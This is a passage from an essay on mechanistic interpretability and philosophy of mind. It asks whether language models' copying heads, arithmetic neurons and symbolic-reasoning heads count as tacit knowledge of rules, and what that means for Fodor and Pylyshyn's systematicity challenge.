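where *own* and *γ* are fixed numbers for that component. A backup that waited for a failure would produce a flat line followed by a rise. Of the 81 later components that the neuron could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and in 52 of these the slope was negative, so they helped more as the signal weakened. On the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven had negative slopes.

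The dose also explains why deleting a neuron can be misleading. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 for a true statement and 2 for a false one, so the midpoint is 4. Setting it to 0 on a true statement gives a dose of −2, which does more than remove the information because it pushes the activity twice as far below the midpoint as a false statement would. Replacing the activity with its value from another text gives a different dose. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case where these two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

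Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse some of what the previous layer wrote, even when no part of the model has been removed. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this effect can't explain its backup name movers. But the finding makes Ahmad and colleagues' account more plausible for other models.

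If that account is right, the intact model has a main cause of copying and several always-active components that oppose it, and the mirror constraint applies to all of them. An opposing component is part of the common mechanism if it opposes copying equally after every token, but is an exception to the rule if it does so only after "the".

### Copying tokens and copying words

Feucht and colleagues describe two kinds of copying head, both active in the intact model. They compare these heads to two routes in human reading, one that sounds out letters and one that goes straight to a word's meaning. People who have lost the sounding-out route may read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

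To find heads that copy whole words, the researchers used words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They placed a word after a string of random tokens and then began to repeat the sequence. They took one head's output from the position just before the word would recur and inserted it into a run whose first half was different, so there was nothing to repeat. If this raised the probability of "ax", the output must have carried information about more than the next token, which was "w". To find heads that copy single tokens, they ran the same test with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

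The two scores were uncorrelated across heads in the four models studied, and few heads ranked near the top on both. In Llama-2-7B, token-copying heads tended to attend to the next token (correlation 0.63), and word-copying heads to the last token of the next word (0.44). There were exceptions, including the head that ranked third for copying tokens, which also attended to the ends of words.

Removing the word-copying heads made the models worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but did not affect their copying of nonsense. Removing the token-copying heads, which the models need to copy nonsense, left translation intact. The results for one model, Pythia-6.9B, were less clear. In another experiment, the researchers took the outputs of 80 word-copying heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different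 word from Japanese to Chinese. The model often produced the Chinese for "child", so these heads seem to carry a meaning that it can express in several languages.

Copying doesn't fail the constraint just because two sets of heads contribute to it, since they don't divide the cases between them. The token-copying heads attend to the next token in meaningful text too, and without them the model paraphrased English sentences. They are plausibly a common cause of all exact copying, while the word-copying heads are an additional cause when the text has a meaning. The word-copying heads are also used in cases that the copying rule doesn't cover, such as translation. The model is best described as tacitly knowing two rules, one about tokens and one about words, which give the same output when it copies an English word.

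### Heads that change jobs

A head can also move from one rule to another during training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* tracks induction heads and function vector heads, which carry information about a task, through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads started as strong induction heads, and their induction scores fell as they took on the new role, but no function vector head became an induction head.

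The researchers consider two explanations. The head may first learn induction as a simpler version of the later mechanism, then stop performing it. Or the head may come to perform both, so that its induction score falls because its attention is divided between them. They prefer the first explanation, partly because function vector heads with low induction scores matter a great deal on their own. However, some of those heads never had high induction scores.

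Either way, what a model tacitly knows has to be relative to a time, just as a person can know a language and later forget it. Following one head through training won't show whether the model still knows the copying rule, because that head may have stopped copying while others continued.

### Adding by rules of thumb

Copying heads mostly seem to share work. In arithmetic, a model may produce the answers a rule requires through many partial mechanisms. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-3-8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama-3-8B, a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer.

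Only about 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5 per cent, were needed for any one operation. Most of them responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. The researchers assigned 91 per cent of the important neurons to patterns like these, and called the result a "bag of heuristics".

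Together, a few crude patterns can pick out an exact answer. Knowing that the answer to 226 − 68 is between 150 and 180 leaves 31 possibilities. If it also ends in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 remain. If it also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 158. Real neurons add to the logits of the numbers that fit their patterns rather than eliminating the others, and the model's answer is the number with the highest logit.

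To check that the neurons caused the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed one pattern. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on problems that fitted the pattern, and generally by less on other problems. It did not fall further because each problem depends on several patterns.

The rule of addition can be stated as one axiom, that for any numbers *x* and *y* the answer is *x* + *y*. The mirror constraint requires a single cause for all the sums this axiom covers. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 would help with 90 + 68 but not with 3 + 4, which might depend on different neurons. The model could then get every sum right but fail the constraint, because different sums would have different causes.

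Each neuron in a bag of heuristics covers many sums, so the bag isn't a list either. The model resembles Syst, whose pronunciation of each string depends on three of its 15 states. But Syst's states mirror the rules of reading one by one, while the neurons mirror a long series of generalisations about ranges and remainders. If the model tacitly knows anything here, it knows those generalisations, and addition is a rule that its answers usually fit. The neurons also developed differently from induction heads. In Pythia-6.9B the heuristics built up gradually over training, with no sign that they had replaced another method.

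Researchers dispute whether this account is complete. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes competing work that finds algorithms. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models place numbers on a helix and add them much as one adds hours on a clock, by turning through one angle and then another. A mechanism that did this for every pair of numbers would be a common cause of all the sums.

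The two accounts may be compatible. A neuron can't respond to answers between 150 and 180 unless something has already combined the two numbers, at least roughly. If a single rotation supplied that information to all the heuristic neurons, addition would have a common cause, and the neurons would only turn the rotation's result into a token. Disrupting the rotation should then damage every sum, while disrupting one heuristic should damage only some. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which studies a related task, also acknowledges that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model, and that its methods can't single out one algorithm.

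The heuristics may not be very uniform. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the neurons that Llama-3-8B uses for arithmetic written in symbols, words and code. Among the addition neurons common to all three formats, 54 per cent followed the same kinds of pattern in each. The average across the four operations was 31 per cent, although partial agreement was much higher.

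Larger models may switch between different methods. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found a formula for how accuracy at addition declines as the numbers get longer. The formula fitted two models but failed completely for Gemini Pro, perhaps because Pro used different algorithms for different lengths. When the prompt made all three models follow the same digit-by-digit procedure, the formula fitted all three. If that explanation is right, Pro divided addition by length, as the made-up dividing model divides copying by word.

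### What "one" can mean

The strictest reading of the mirror constraint would require one component, such as a single head. But the boundary between two heads can be arbitrary. If two heads attend to every position with the same weights, *A_ij*, and have output matrices W₁ and W₂, together they add

sum over *j* of *A_ij* W₁ *x_j* + sum over *j* of *A_ij* W₂ *x_j* = sum over *j* of *A_ij* (W₁ + W₂) *x_j*.

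A single larger head could add exactly the same thing. Whether a model knows a rule shouldn't depend on which of these descriptions an engineer prefers. A single component can also be part of more than one mechanism. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that one head in GPT-2 small matters both for copying digits and for completing web addresses.

Requiring only that the components be of one type would be too lenient. List's 125 states would meet that requirement, since each links a string to a pronunciation, and so would a thousand induction heads that each copied after a different set of fifty tokens.

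The best reading is that the transitions must have one explanation, in which the same parts do the same job in every case. An explanation of how the sharing model predicts *anvil* after *velvet* also explains how it predicts *pepper* after *salt*, once we change the words. For the dividing model, we would have to change the head as well. The explanation must also leave out parts that make no difference. Otherwise "the whole network did it" would count as one explanation of everything, which was the problem with Schröder's proposal.

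### Measuring "approximately"

Real models will rarely use exactly the same parts to exactly the same extent in every case. Davies allowed that a network's knowledge of a rule might be approximately true, but a useful notion of degree needs a number. One candidate is how much two randomly chosen transitions covered by the rule depend on the same parts.

For a transition *t*, let *s_k*(*t*) be the share of the support for the correct answer that comes from component *k*, measured with the other components held fixed. The shares for each transition add up to 1. The overlap between two transitions is then

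overlap(*t*, *t′*) = sum over *k* of the smaller of *s_k*(*t*) and *s_k*(*t′*),

and the degree of causal systematicity is the average overlap over many random pairs. Dividing 1 by this average gives an effective number of mechanisms.

| Model | Average overlap | Effective number of mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads that share all the work | 1 | 1 |
| Two heads that each handle half the tokens | 0.5 | 2 |
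| Token-copying heads alone on nonsense, and an even split with word-copying heads on English | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| A separate entry for each of 2.5 billion pairs | Almost 0 | 2.5 billion |

The third row applies if half the transitions are nonsense and half are English. The last row counts only the entries, not the search routine.

The measure needs a separate calculation for components that oppose the correct answer, because their shares are negative. The result also depends on how finely we divide the network, so we can compare models fairly only if we divide them in similar ways. Heads can also score high without applying one test of sameness. The head that stores two separate points for every token would score 1, because its agreements are in the embeddings. We would still need to test it with new tokens.

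Davies's "approximately" concerns this degree of overlap, which is also different from how accurately a rule describes a model's behaviour. A model could add perfectly with a low overlap, or copy badly through one mechanism that is always at work but too weak.

Treating tacit knowledge as a matter of degree doesn't reopen Quine's challenge. Evans needed a fact about the speaker that favours one of two equivalent theories, and a difference in how closely they match the causes is such a fact. If addition had an overlap of 0.1 across all sums but 0.9 across sums with answers between 150 and 180, a theory with an axiom for that range would describe the model more accurately than a theory with one axiom for addition. There is no natural point at which a high overlap becomes tacit knowledge, so it is more informative to report the overlap itself, with the rule and the set of cases used to calculate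 it.

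## What the verdict means for the systematicity debate

A model that can complete "velvet anvil … velvet" can usually complete "anvil velvet … anvil" too. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn based an argument against neural networks on similar pairs of abilities, though theirs were abilities to think and understand.

### The dilemma

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) restates the argument with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". Anyone who understands it can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A mind that understood one sentence but not the other would be "punctate", and there don't seem to be any such minds. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a theory of the mind should explain why.

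A classical symbol system represents the sentence's meaning as I(*a*, *b*, *c*), with one symbol for introducing and one for each person. The system needs these four symbols and a way of arranging them to build this expression, so it can also build I(*b*, *a*, *c*). It uses the same parts to make inferences. To conclude that someone introduced Bill to Claire, it replaces *a* with a variable that means "someone", and this step works whoever did the introducing.

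Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, describes Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions for a classical system. First, the system builds complex representations from simple ones, so that the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. Second, its operations respond to that structure. A mind that met both conditions would have a language of thought.

A table can produce the same behaviour as a classical system. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine minds whose language has only four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A table with four entries is probably the most efficient way to store this language. But if all these minds have all four sentences, the table doesn't explain why, since a table can just as easily have three entries.

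This resembles Evans's contrast between listiform and articulated theories, but Evans wanted to know which theory is true of a particular speaker, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why no speaker understands some sentences but not closely related ones. Finding a mechanism inside one speaker could answer Evans's question without answering theirs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge puts connectionists in a dilemma, which McLaughlin (2009) defends in *Systematicity redux*. If connectionism can't explain why thought is systematic, it is an inadequate theory of the mind. If it explains this by implementing a language of thought, it isn't an alternative to the classical theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't object to networks as an account of how the brain implements a symbol system, and they noted that connectionists agreed networks could do this.

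They also argued from productivity, the ability to think an unlimited number of thoughts. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) points out that the argument from systematicity is stronger because it assumes only that nobody's abilities are punctate, not that anyone's are infinite.

### From possible to guaranteed

Fodor and McLaughlin made the demand stricter in 1990. They wanted systematicity to follow from the architecture as a matter of scientific law. Showing that a network could be capable of systematic thought was not enough for them, because someone could also wire a network to represent *aRb* and not *bRa*. According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they called the basic theory of connectionism "absolutely indifferent" between the two kinds of network.

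Their main target was Smolensky, who had accepted that networks need some equivalent of sentence structure and had proposed one. In his scheme, each word is a vector called a filler, and each place in the sentence is a vector called a role. Multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role gives their tensor product, and the sentence is the sum of these tensor products. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same fillers in different roles, so the network can tell them apart.

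Fodor and McLaughlin replied that these fillers are not real constituents. They stipulated that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other occurs. The word "John" is physically present in a written "John loves Mary", but they thought nothing in Smolensky's sum is present in the same way. They argued that the network's operations can't respond to parts that aren't there.

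Evans had proposed a related principle, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who can think that John is happy must also be able to think that John is bald, if they know what it is to be bald, and that Harry is happy, if they can think about Harry. For Evans, this was a condition on having thoughts at all. A creature that responded to John's happiness but could not think anything else about John, or think that anyone else is happy, would not be thinking that John is happy. Evans explained the structure of a thought by the abilities the thinker exercises in having it, without assuming that the brain contains a symbol for each element.

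### From concepts to a language of thought

Drawing on Evans, Davies tried to show that the symbols follow from the abilities. His argument starts from what it is to have a concept, rather than from observations about which minds exist. He presented a version in 1989, which he later described in *Aunty's Argument and Armchair Knowledge* (2004) as "relatively non-empirical in character", and then set out the argument in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991).

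Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, illustrates the starting point with bachelors. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can conclude that Oscar is unmarried and that Elmer is unmarried. On Davies's view, both inferences come from one ability, mastery of the concept of a bachelor. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. A thinker's inferences from "*a* is a bachelor", "*b* is a bachelor" and so on all show mastery of one concept.
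2. If they show one ability, a common state of the thinker explains them, so the thinker's inferences are causally systematic.
3. A single mechanism can carry out all these inferences only if the states it works on share a physical property that engages it. Thoughts about bachelors therefore share a syntactic property.
4. The same reasoning applies to the thinker's other concepts. The states behind thoughts must therefore have a structure that matches the concepts in them, which amounts to a language of thought.

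Davies added that a mechanism counts as the common cause only if it takes the thinker from premise to conclusion in the way the pattern describes, and not merely because every inference involves it. This excludes the search routine of a look-up table, which is involved in every answer but doesn't determine what any answer is.

Schröder, who had objected that Davies's criterion puts networks in the same class as look-up tables, also rejected this argument. He thought Davies's notion of a syntactic property was too weak to establish a language of thought, at least for a process's input states. In Davies's coin sorter, for example, five-cent coins share a diameter that determines where they go, so they have a syntactic property in Davies's sense even though they aren't sentences.

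Davies could reply that a thought must have a separate property for each concept in it, but a coin can also have several relevant properties. A machine that sorted coins by five diameters and by whether they were magnetic would distinguish ten kinds of coin and treat every combination systematically. Yet diameter and magnetism are properties of the whole coin, not parts of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor held that constituents are parts, and that a complex representation can't occur unless its parts do. Davies's argument shows at most that thoughts have independent properties, which are enough for systematic processing but not for a language of thought as Fodor conceived it.

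Schröder also argued that Davies begs the question. If he does, it is probably in step 2, which moves from one ability to one underlying state. A connectionist can agree that the inferences about Oscar and Elmer both show mastery of the concept, but still deny that one state inside the thinker explains both. Egan makes much the same complaint, that Davies's picture of concept mastery comes from the classical theory of the mind. She adds that even causal systematicity doesn't entail a language of thought, because the states involved need not form a language.

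Davies's argument also implied that human beings would not be thinkers if the best theory of them described a distributed network. He thought such networks lack the shared states that the argument requires, because the patterns that represent coffee vary with context. The only way he saw to avoid this alarming conclusion was a form of behaviourism, on which producing the right behaviour is enough to be a thinker.

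Egan denies that these are the only options. She says that people who explain one another's actions by beliefs assume that beliefs are internal causes, but assume nothing about how those causes are built. Children attribute beliefs competently by the age of six or seven, without a theory of cognitive architecture. But behaviour alone isn't enough for having beliefs, because a robot that Martians controlled remotely would have none of its own, however human it seemed. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a definite role in genetics even if the chemicals that make it up have no distinct role in biochemistry.

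Egan's reply is convincing about ordinary talk of beliefs, but it doesn't undermine Davies's criterion, because whether a system is causally systematic doesn't depend on what ordinary people assume about it.

### Completing a pair in both orders

If an induction head matches every token by comparing it with itself, and copies every token by the same transformation, then the same explanation covers how it completes "velvet anvil … velvet" and "anvil velvet … anvil". Swapping the two words throughout a correct account of one completion gives a correct account of the other.

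A model can satisfy the mirror constraint without being systematic in this way, because whether it is systematic depends on which theory of copying it mirrors. The four-word circuit has a separate matching weight for each word. Setting only the weight for *anvil* to 0 would make the circuit punctate. It would still complete "velvet anvil salt velvet" with *anvil*, but given "anvil velvet salt anvil", it would spread its attention evenly and predict *anvil* again instead of *velvet*.

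This can happen because the two completions use different entries. One matches *velvet* and copies *anvil*, and the other matches *anvil* and copies *velvet*. A model with separate entries is like a speaker who has one word for John when he loves someone and another for John when someone loves him. That speaker could easily understand "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Testing the so far untested prediction about new tokens would show whether an ordinary language model has a general test of sameness, so it matters for this debate as well.

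Copying might seem too simple to involve anything like *aRb*, but the circuit does represent one relation, that of coming immediately before. It has to distinguish "velvet anvil" from "anvil velvet". Adding the two words' embeddings wouldn't do this, since the sum is (1, 1, 0, 0) in either order. The circuit keeps the position's own token apart from the record of the preceding one:

| Text | State at the second word: own token | State at the second word: preceding token |
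|---|---|---|
| velvet anvil | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| anvil velvet | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |

These eight numbers are a small example of Smolensky's scheme. The words are the fillers, and the roles are (1, 0) for "own token" and (0, 1) for "preceding token". The top row of the table is the tensor product of *anvil* with the first role plus the tensor product of *velvet* with the second.

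The induction head responds to the parts of such a sum, which Fodor and McLaughlin doubted that operations could do. The head's matching weights use the record of the preceding token, and its copying weights use the position's own token. If we changed the record at *anvil* from *velvet* to *salt*, the head would attend to *anvil* after *salt* instead of after *velvet*, but it would still copy *anvil*. In GPT-2, both parts are spread over the same 768 numbers, but a head's weights can respond mainly to one part.

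It is less clear that *velvet* counts as the same symbol in both roles. In a trained model, the previous-token head transforms the vector for *velvet* before writing it, so the written vector may look nothing like the original embedding. A word in capitals is still the same word because readers treat both forms alike. Similarly, whether the two forms of *velvet* are one symbol depends on whether the head relates them by a general method or by a match stored for that token.

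### Is the circuit classical?

A classicist can make a good case that the copying circuit is a classical system because it meets the two defining conditions. Its states have parts whose arrangement affects what the states represent, and its operations respond to that arrangement. The copying rule is written nowhere in the weights, but it doesn't have to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory requires explicit representations of what a thinker thinks about, but not of every rule for handling them. Aydede would also set aside Fodor and McLaughlin's stipulation about constituents. He argues that a system that meets the two conditions has a language of thought whether its parts are laid out side by side or only implicit in a sum.

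On this view, success at copying supports the second half of the dilemma, because the network succeeds by implementing a small symbol system. *The best game in town* defends this position, arguing that continued research has only made symbolic structures look more flexible and better supported.

Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*, draws the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence. He takes induction heads to perform a "fuzzy" kind of variable binding, the linking of a role to whatever currently fills it. The network stores the filler in some directions of a vector, but these directions don't always work like separate memory slots, so a role can be more or less independent of its filler. Millière accepts that such networks have real constituent structure but denies that it is classical. He argues that the language of thought hypothesis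 would become trivial if any constituent structure counted as a language of thought.

In the four-word circuit, a record of *velvet* with a little *salt* mixed in slightly weakened the head's attention to *anvil*. Voltages in a computer's memory also vary, but the computer treats every voltage within a certain range as a 1, so small errors disappear. An induction head can come close to removing small errors if its matching weights are large enough. With weights of 20 instead of 4, its attention to *anvil* would stay above 99.9999 per cent despite the blended record.

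The size of a weight partly determines how classical the circuit is. Aydede points out that implementation, in computer scientists' technical sense, requires a precise and complete mapping between the program and whatever runs it. A head with very strong matching would come close to implementing the copying rule in that sense. Trained heads are less exact, and most of those that Oskin measured in Mistral-7B divided their attention among several operations. Millière's description fits them better. A symbolic rule would predict most of what they copy, but predicting how strongly they copy it would require knowing the vectors.

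One could also argue that copying has no bearing on the debate. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote about thoughts, which are true or false and have meaningful parts, whereas "velvet anvil" is just two adjacent words. A photocopier reproduces "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" equally well, but that does not explain how people understand them.

This objection goes too far, because the state at *anvil* represents *velvet* as having come immediately before it, which is true or false of the text. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the cognitive level is any level at which a system's states represent the world, and they explicitly included representations of words. The objection is right that the copying circuit doesn't represent what the words mean, since it would treat "loves" and "hates" the same way.

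### Training could have gone otherwise

Fodor and McLaughlin would also object even to a perfect copying circuit, because nothing about transformers guarantees that they will contain one. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a model with one attention layer can fail to learn general copying. Şahin and colleagues removed most of the training signal for copying and got a model that rarely continued random sequences. If the same architecture can produce models with and without copying, the architecture can't explain the copying.

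This is correct, but the classical theory has a similar problem, because reusable symbols don't make a system systematic unless its rules also allow them to be rearranged. According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa made this point with a computer that has separate symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loving, hating and fearing. Its program could let it write "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John".

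Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that a symbolic system can be punctate, but they argue that symbolic systems are systematic by default, in the sense that a punctate one has to be more complicated. The simple rule allows any three names to fill the places in I(*a*, *b*, *c*). A rule that allowed only Ann to introduce people would have to divide the names into two groups, and someone would have to explain the division.

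An induction head with a general test of sameness is systematic by default in the same sense. Making it complete "velvet anvil … velvet" but not the reverse would require an extra term in its weights for that exception. A classical system with the simple rule and a network with the general test are therefore equally systematic by default. Neither kind of architecture by itself explains why systems come to have the simple rule or the general test, so that still needs an explanation.

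Researchers have part of an explanation for copying. D'Angelo and colleagues proved that if training treats all tokens alike and starts from suitably neutral weights, the network will match them all equally. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) also describes grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to handle new ones correctly. The network often becomes less complex as this happens, apparently because one general mechanism replaces many memorised cases.

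*Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* treats those arguments as inferences to the best explanation, where a better explanation is simpler and less ad hoc. By that standard, an appeal to training is legitimate if its assumptions about training are plausible for independent reasons. The assumption that text repeats itself plainly meets this condition, because anyone can check it without looking at a network. The explanation is still incomplete, because the proof assumes that all tokens are alike, which isn't true of English. It also doesn't cover relations that training text gives a model little reason to learn.

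### Rules about patterns

Copying always involves the particular token to be copied, but Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a more abstract task. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern and the start of a third. After "salt velvet salt", "anvil pepper anvil" and "lamp river", the next word should be "lamp", because the pattern is ABA. Other problems followed the pattern ABB. They drew the tokens at random from the vocabulary so that familiar associations between words could not help. The model was right 95 per cent of the time.

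The proposed mechanism has three stages. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" attend from the third word of each example to the earlier word that it repeats, and pass on that word's position but not its identity. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use these positions to predict which role comes next. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that fills this role in the unfinished example. Programmers call this last step dereferencing, which means using a variable to look up its current value.

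To test whether a state carries a role or a word, they used pairs of texts like these:

| Text | Pattern | Correct next word |
|---|---|---|
| salt velvet salt, anvil pepper anvil, lamp river | ABA | lamp |
| velvet salt salt, pepper anvil anvil, river lamp | ABB | lamp |

Both texts lead to "lamp", which is the first word of the unfinished example in the first text and the second word in the second text. Suppose we take a state from the model's run on the second text and insert it into the run on the first. If the state carries the word "lamp", the prediction should stay the same. If it carries the instruction to repeat the second word, the prediction should shift towards "river", which was not the right answer for either text.

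Yang and colleagues found a fairly small set of heads whose states shifted the prediction in this way. They also found that the symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary induction heads. From these swaps and ablations, they concluded that the mechanism is necessary and sufficient for the task, and that networks may reason by developing their own symbolic mechanisms.

This is better evidence for variables than the copying circuit provides, because the state that causes the prediction stands for a role that any word can fill. But the mechanism is still far from a language of thought. It doesn't combine roles into larger expressions, and the task has only two patterns and two roles, which amount to little more than "first word" and "second word". The published scores are also averages over many sets of words, so they don't show whether the same heads contribute the same amount for every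 word, as Davies's criterion requires.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch on this kind of task also develop symbol abstraction heads, but reproduce only some of the signs found in large language models. In these models, the heads identify which pattern the example follows, and a rotation then applies it to the unfinished example. Training seems to produce the first stage fairly readily, but not always the same method for the rest.

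In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied a task closer to ordinary programming. They trained a transformer on short programs that set variables to numbers or to other variables. If a program sets *b* to 7 and then *a* to *b*, *a* is 7, and some problems required the model to follow a chain of four such steps. The model first guessed, then used a shallow rule that favoured early lines, and finally developed a general mechanism for following the chains. Unlike simple copying, following a chain requires the model to use the result of one look-up in the next. The intermediate phase also supports Fodor and McLaughlin's point, since a model whose training stopped there would have the same architecture but no general mechanism.

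### One relation and many thoughts

A copying circuit with a general test of sameness handles 2.5 billion ordered pairs, but only one relation between them. Systematic thought requires the same elements to work across many relations. Suppose someone can think about ten people and ten relations, such as loving and fearing. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 thoughts of the form *aRb*, including thoughts that someone loves or fears themselves. On an articulated theory with one state for each person and one for each relation, the state for John contributes to 190 of these thoughts, and the state for loving contributes to 100.

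The thinker also has to draw conclusions from these thoughts, such as inferring from "John loves Mary" that someone loves Mary and that John loves someone. Egan explains that, on Davies's view, whatever state realises a concept has to be at work in every process that involves the concept. Finding a common cause for one kind of transition, such as copying, doesn't show that the same state is at work in all the others. The heads that Feucht and colleagues found to copy whole words come a little closer to meeting this requirement, because the model also uses them to translate and to find synonyms.

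Philosophers and cognitive scientists still disagree about how much networks have achieved. Much of the recent dispute concerns Lake and Baroni (2023), who trained a transformer on small invented languages. For example, if "dax" means a red disc and "dax blicket" means three red discs, the model has to work out what "kiki blicket" means from the meaning of "kiki". Millière describes the results as human-like systematic generalisation, with accuracy and mistakes similar to those of humans.

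Goodale and Mascarenhas found in further tests that the model struggled with rules only slightly different from those in its training, and was unsystematic even on many problems of the kind it had trained on. They also argue that systematic behaviour would not have been enough, because Lake and Baroni don't explain why their training method produces it when it does. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations, and holds that the original challenge concerned representations.

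These failures occurred in one model trained for one task, and they don't show what larger language models can do. The complaint about explanation is more general, and research on circuits addresses it directly. For copying, we can say which parts of the network handle both orders of a pair and what would have to change for the network to handle only one. Beckmann and Queloz treat the discovery of a circuit that connects many facts as the highest of their three kinds of machine understanding. They add that language models often run several mechanisms in parallel, which makes this understanding very different from a person's.

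Researchers could test whether a language model has the shared states that systematic thought requires. They would give it stories that cover all 1,000 combinations of ten people and ten relations, then disrupt whatever state identifies John as the one who loves or fears someone. If the model uses the same state when John is the one loved or feared, its answers should go wrong for all 190 combinations that include him. If it uses a different state for that role, only the 100 combinations in which he comes first should be affected.
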